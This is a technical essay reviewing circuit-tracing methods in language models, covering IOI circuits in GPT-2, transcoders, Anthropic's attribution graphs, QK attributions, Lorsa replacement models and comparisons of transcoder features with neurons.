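*Interpretability in the Wild* did not determine what the larger signal encoded, but guessed that it was mostly the distance between the two "John"s. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* tested the question on the same model with separately trained SAEs. It appeared a month after the paper by Ge and colleagues, which it credits with also finding "and" features.

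Ge et al. first zeroed the features in layer 5's attention output, one at a time, at the second "John". Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. All three are active on repeated words. Two matter when the first "John" came before "and", and the third matters when it came after.

In a second experiment, which did not use SAEs, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. In one set of prompts, they changed all the names and added text at the beginning and between the two "John"s, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93 per cent of its logit difference, on a scale where zero is the result of removing those outputs entirely. In another set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model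 retained 43 per cent.

This strongly supports the middle of both routes. The distance between the names can't be the main signal, because changing it in the first set of prompts had little effect. But the exact word may matter less than its role. With "plus" in place of "and", the model kept 68 per cent, more than with any of the other five substitutes, and a related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or".

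The evidence for the last step is uneven. The same researchers followed one path from layer 5, through S-inhibition head 8.6, to the attention of name mover head 9.9, and split the attention score into feature pairs. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs explained 62 per cent of the variance in the scores. These pairs raised attention to the name after "and" when John came first, as the consecutive entity route requires, and lowered it when Mary came first. The lower attention agrees with the suppression Ge and colleagues describe, but it only explains how the model avoids "John". The experiment measured attention to the second name, so it gives no evidence that a centred entity feature draws attention to "Mary" in that case.

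The late layers of any such circuit also warrant caution. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* did not produce an end-to-end IOI circuit because its SAEs for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 distorted the model's behaviour on the task. Those for layers 7 to 11 recovered 76 to 89 per cent of the loss on ordinary text. Ge and colleagues' SAEs for the same layers recovered 85 to 91 per cent, with several times as many active features. They may be good enough, which could be tested by running them on IOI prompts and checking whether GPT-2 still prefers "Mary" by the same margin.

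### The missing interventions

Ge and colleagues did not switch off or alter any of these features in the original model to see whether its output changed. Their reason is backup behaviour, in which other components compensate for a disabled one. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that disabling all three name mover heads in the IOI circuit reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. That result alone would make the name movers, the most important heads in the circuit, look unimportant.

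Backup behaviour makes it hard to measure one part's importance by removing it, but it interferes less with testing a whole circuit by disabling everything else. *Interpretability in the Wild* ran this second kind of test on its circuit of 26 heads, which retained 87 per cent of the logit difference. It then disabled some of the same heads in both the circuit and the full model. For the worst sets of heads, the two models' scores differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the full model's normal score of 3.56. So the circuit was missing something important that the first test had not revealed. The recovery figure that Ge and colleagues compute from the leaves resembles that first test, but they compute it without running the altered model to check the result.

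The explanations are also based on very few examples: one template for brackets, one sentence for induction and two for the IOI circuits. Ge and colleagues warn that their analysis is specific to certain inputs and might not generalise, which they see as the trade-off for such fine detail.

GPT-2 completes both IOI sentences correctly, but in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 Small answered 79.7 per cent of IOI prompts correctly. A circuit from a successful prompt can't show whether the other fifth fail because the "and" signal is missing, a suppressor is too strong or a different word scores higher at the end. Running the method on matched successes and failures would take little compute and would show which parts of the two routes change when the answer does.

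## How does the method relate to later attribution graphs?

Dunefsky and colleagues were also using transcoders to trace GPT-2 Small in the spring of 2024. They published their first results in a blog post at the end of April and a full paper in June. Ge and colleagues, at Fudan, published their paper in between, on 22 May. They originally called transcoders "skip SAEs", which suggests that the two groups worked independently. Dunefsky and colleagues credit Templeton and colleagues and Li and colleagues with first proposing transcoders, though not with exploring them.

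The two papers have different strengths. Dunefsky and colleagues did more to show that transcoders are good tools. They trained transcoders on GPT-2 Small and two larger models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as good as SAEs. In a blind test of 50 random features of each type, they found a clear meaning for 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

Ge and colleagues broke down attention further than Dunefsky and colleagues, whose graphs use transcoder features and whole attention heads as nodes and take the attention scores as given. Ge and colleagues also split attention outputs into features and explained the scores through pairs of features. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep its few strongest contributors, and repeat the process for each of them, whereas Ge and colleagues' Hierarchical Attribution covers the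 whole graph in one backward pass.

### Anthropic's version

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the approach to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They called the results attribution graphs and named the two 2024 papers as the work most similar to their own. They say the core logic of their graphs is essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, but they do not say that they built on the work of Ge and colleagues.

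All three groups replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold attention patterns at their recorded values. They then compute edges with stop-gradients, which treat non-linear components as constants during the backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues list four differences: cross-layer features, a more global pruning method, error nodes that stay in the graph, and a better interface for reading the result.

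A cross-layer transcoder has features that read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the notation used earlier, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_D^{k\to\ell} f_k,$$

where $f_k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. The purpose is to shorten the graph. Models often amplify the same information at layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

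Cross-layer features also left less of the computation unexplained. The replacement score is the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features, not error nodes. In two example graphs for a prompt ending in "telephone", it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. The completeness score, which also counts nodes whose inputs are only partly explained, hardly differed (0.80 and 0.78).

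The shorter paths may not match how the model computes its output. If GPT-2 or Haiku builds up "Copenhagen" over seven layers, with Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, a graph that shows this as one step is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. Cross-layer transcoders also need many more decoder weights per feature, and training one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, is estimated to take 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU.

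Per-layer transcoders are therefore still in use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them with frozen attention and error terms to trace Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and each graph took from a few seconds to a minute or two. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tries a change that takes less compute, setting a single limit on active features that layers share. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the average replacement score by 0.04 over a fixed quota for each layer. Work on cross-layer transcoders has meanwhile returned to GPT-2, where the open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reaches a replacement score of about 0.8.

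### What survives pruning

Hierarchical Attribution cuts nodes as it goes, but Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's total influence on the output before they cut anything. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

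The later attribution graph method ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence. It then removes weak edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

In the earlier worked example, the target receives 2.0 from $u$, 0.3 from each of $w_1$ and $w_2$, and −0.5 from $s$. The absolute values add up to 3.1, so $s$ has 16 per cent of the influence on the target, and $z$, which acts through $w_1$ and $w_2$, has 19 per cent. With the default threshold of 80 per cent, Anthropic's method keeps only $u$ and $x$, as Hierarchical Attribution did. At 90 per cent it adds $z$ and $s$, so it can keep a suppressing node such as $s$, which Hierarchical Attribution never can. But it still cuts $w_1$ and $w_2$, which leaves $z$ with no path to the target, the problem Hierarchical Attribution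 was meant to fix. Ignoring signs also makes a node look important when its helpful and harmful routes cancel out.

A more important difference is how the methods treat SAE errors. Ge and colleagues delete the errors before they start. Ameisen and colleagues add them back as fixed inputs, so that on the prompt in question their "local replacement model" reproduces every activation and output of the original. A reader can then see where the explanation is incomplete. In one case they asked Haiku for malware, with the spelling scrambled, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the source of the refusal, and a graph without error nodes would not have shown why.

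Even a pruned graph takes work to read. Pruning the graph for one acronym prompt left 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 at a setting that prunes less. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features into "supernodes" by hand because no automatic method did this well enough. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library in May 2025, with an interactive interface hosted by Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features.

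### Do the connections hold on other prompts?

Ge and colleagues hoped that the edges they traced on one input would also be informative about others. They reason that if a feature's main contributor is active again on a new prompt, the feature will probably be active too, unless something new suppresses it. Dunefsky and colleagues had the same goal and made it their main argument for transcoders.

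Ameisen and colleagues found that the fixed weights between features are hard to use in this way. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together, whose connections have no effect. Even among the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes much of this noise, but the result then depends on the data as well as the weights. The fixed weights were most informative in the narrow domain of two-digit addition, where most connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" fed features for sums that end in 5.

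### Testing the graphs on the model

Unlike Ge and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. For example, Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph, because a separate path carries the rough size of the sum.

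They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, deleting each feature in turn and measuring how the features downstream changed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is a good result, but part of the agreement follows from the test's design. They kept attention patterns frozen, so the same fixed weights produce both the predicted and the measured effect of a direct edge, and the two are almost certain to match. The test is therefore informative mainly about whether the graph predicts indirect effects correctly.

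Over longer distances, a change to the local replacement model often has a different effect from the same change to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two and found that one layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The discrepancies then grew with every layer, much faster in the size of the effect than in its direction. They suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation denominators, which Baroni and colleagues had found to be a poor approximation in GPT-2. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well, but their errors built up slightly faster.

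None of these tests used the Fudan team's graphs, but those graphs depend on the same kind of substitution. It seems reasonable to trust the two-layer bracket circuit more than the long chains that end in "Mary".

### The attention gap

The 2025 graphs were a step back in one respect, because they take attention patterns as given and so don't explain why a model attends to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". Their graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. They concede that earlier methods could explain such cases, and that for many prompts the omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". Ge and colleagues had already traced why the model attended to the earlier word in their "WebM"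 example.

Four months later, Anthropic added the missing step in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Like the Fudan team, Kamath and colleagues split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which they called QK attributions. They describe the closest earlier work as a study that did this for important heads in the IOI task, within transcoder-based graphs. The description fits the paper by Ge and colleagues. They add that the earlier study chose its heads from previous manual analysis, whereas they wanted to calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

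Tracing edges through attention heads is difficult with transcoders alone, because two features several layers apart can be connected through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. One solution, which Ge and colleagues already used, is to put features on the output of every attention layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one attention layer. When Kamath and colleagues tried this in a larger model, errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graph. To keep errors small, they put SAEs on the residual stream instead, which meant giving up the linear edges through MLPs that Ge and colleagues had built their method around.

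The new graphs do explain why Haiku predicts "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads attend partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" for these heads' attention only, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they found a second kind of match running in parallel, between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary", which is the same mechanism as in the "WebM" circuit.

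Their experiment also shows that backup behaviour is real but can be partly controlled for. To change Haiku's answer, they had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all its heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. However, QK attributions, like the Fudan method, do not directly explain the competition between positions.

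The OpenMOSS team instead replaced the attention layers as well. The first part of this work, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), dates to April 2025, according to the team's software library, *Llamascopium*. Lorsa replaces a layer's heads with a much larger number of tiny ones, only a few of which are active at a time. Each carries a single direction from one position to another. A Lorsa feature has its own attention pattern, so one can directly examine why it attended to a given word, whereas an attention feature in the 2024 graphs could draw on several heads that attended for different reasons.

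In February 2026 the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in *Bridging the Attention Gap* and called the result a Complete Replacement Model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the work as an extension of Anthropic's circuit tracing, so here the influence ran from Anthropic to Fudan. Since April 2026, anyone has been able to generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Attention features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles, and selecting a triangle shows the feature pairs that directed its attention. Replacing the attention layers too has the drawback of adding a second approximation.

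Another approach is to change the model instead of the explanation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further, pushing most of its attention to zero, and then built attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. To account for 90 per cent of the attribution along an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one. The graphs are much simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the way GPT-2 did.

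### Were the neurons good enough?

Ge and colleagues' argument for replacing MLPs assumes that neurons are poor units of explanation, as does most of this later work. Ameisen and colleagues seemed to confirm this assumption when they found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on their measures.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and compared each feature's read and write directions with those of every neuron in the layer. A distinct group of features matched a single neuron in both the read and the write direction. These "neuron features" were a minority of all features but were active far more often than the rest, and in late layers they typically made up around half of all feature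 activations. In the largest Gemma 3 model the share was 82.8 per cent.

The other features varied more between training runs, so a second transcoder could give a different circuit for the same prompt. They also failed to match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Matching the Jacobian matters more for circuit tracing than reconstructing the output does, because the graph's edges are supposed to capture that kind of response. A feature can help reconstruct the MLP's output and still misrepresent what produced it.

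Neurons also did well in a direct comparison with transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small linear correction on top. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model with transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Without the correction, neurons did badly, which agrees with what Ameisen and colleagues had reported.

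Transcoders kept some advantages over neurons. They were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest activation fell on the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but much less so at ordinary activation levels. In attribution graphs, one widely used family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons for the same number of active units.

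It is hard to say how far this undermines the case for replacing GPT-2's MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only models with gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals together, and GPT-2 has the older, simpler kind. In the models where they measured the share of neuron features by layer, they also found few in early layers. The bracket and induction circuits get most of their MLP features from GPT-2's first few layers, so the transcoder may well have been useful there. In late layers, the argument from polysemantic neurons looks much weaker than it did in 2024, and a transcoder may take a lot of compute to find units that the model already had.
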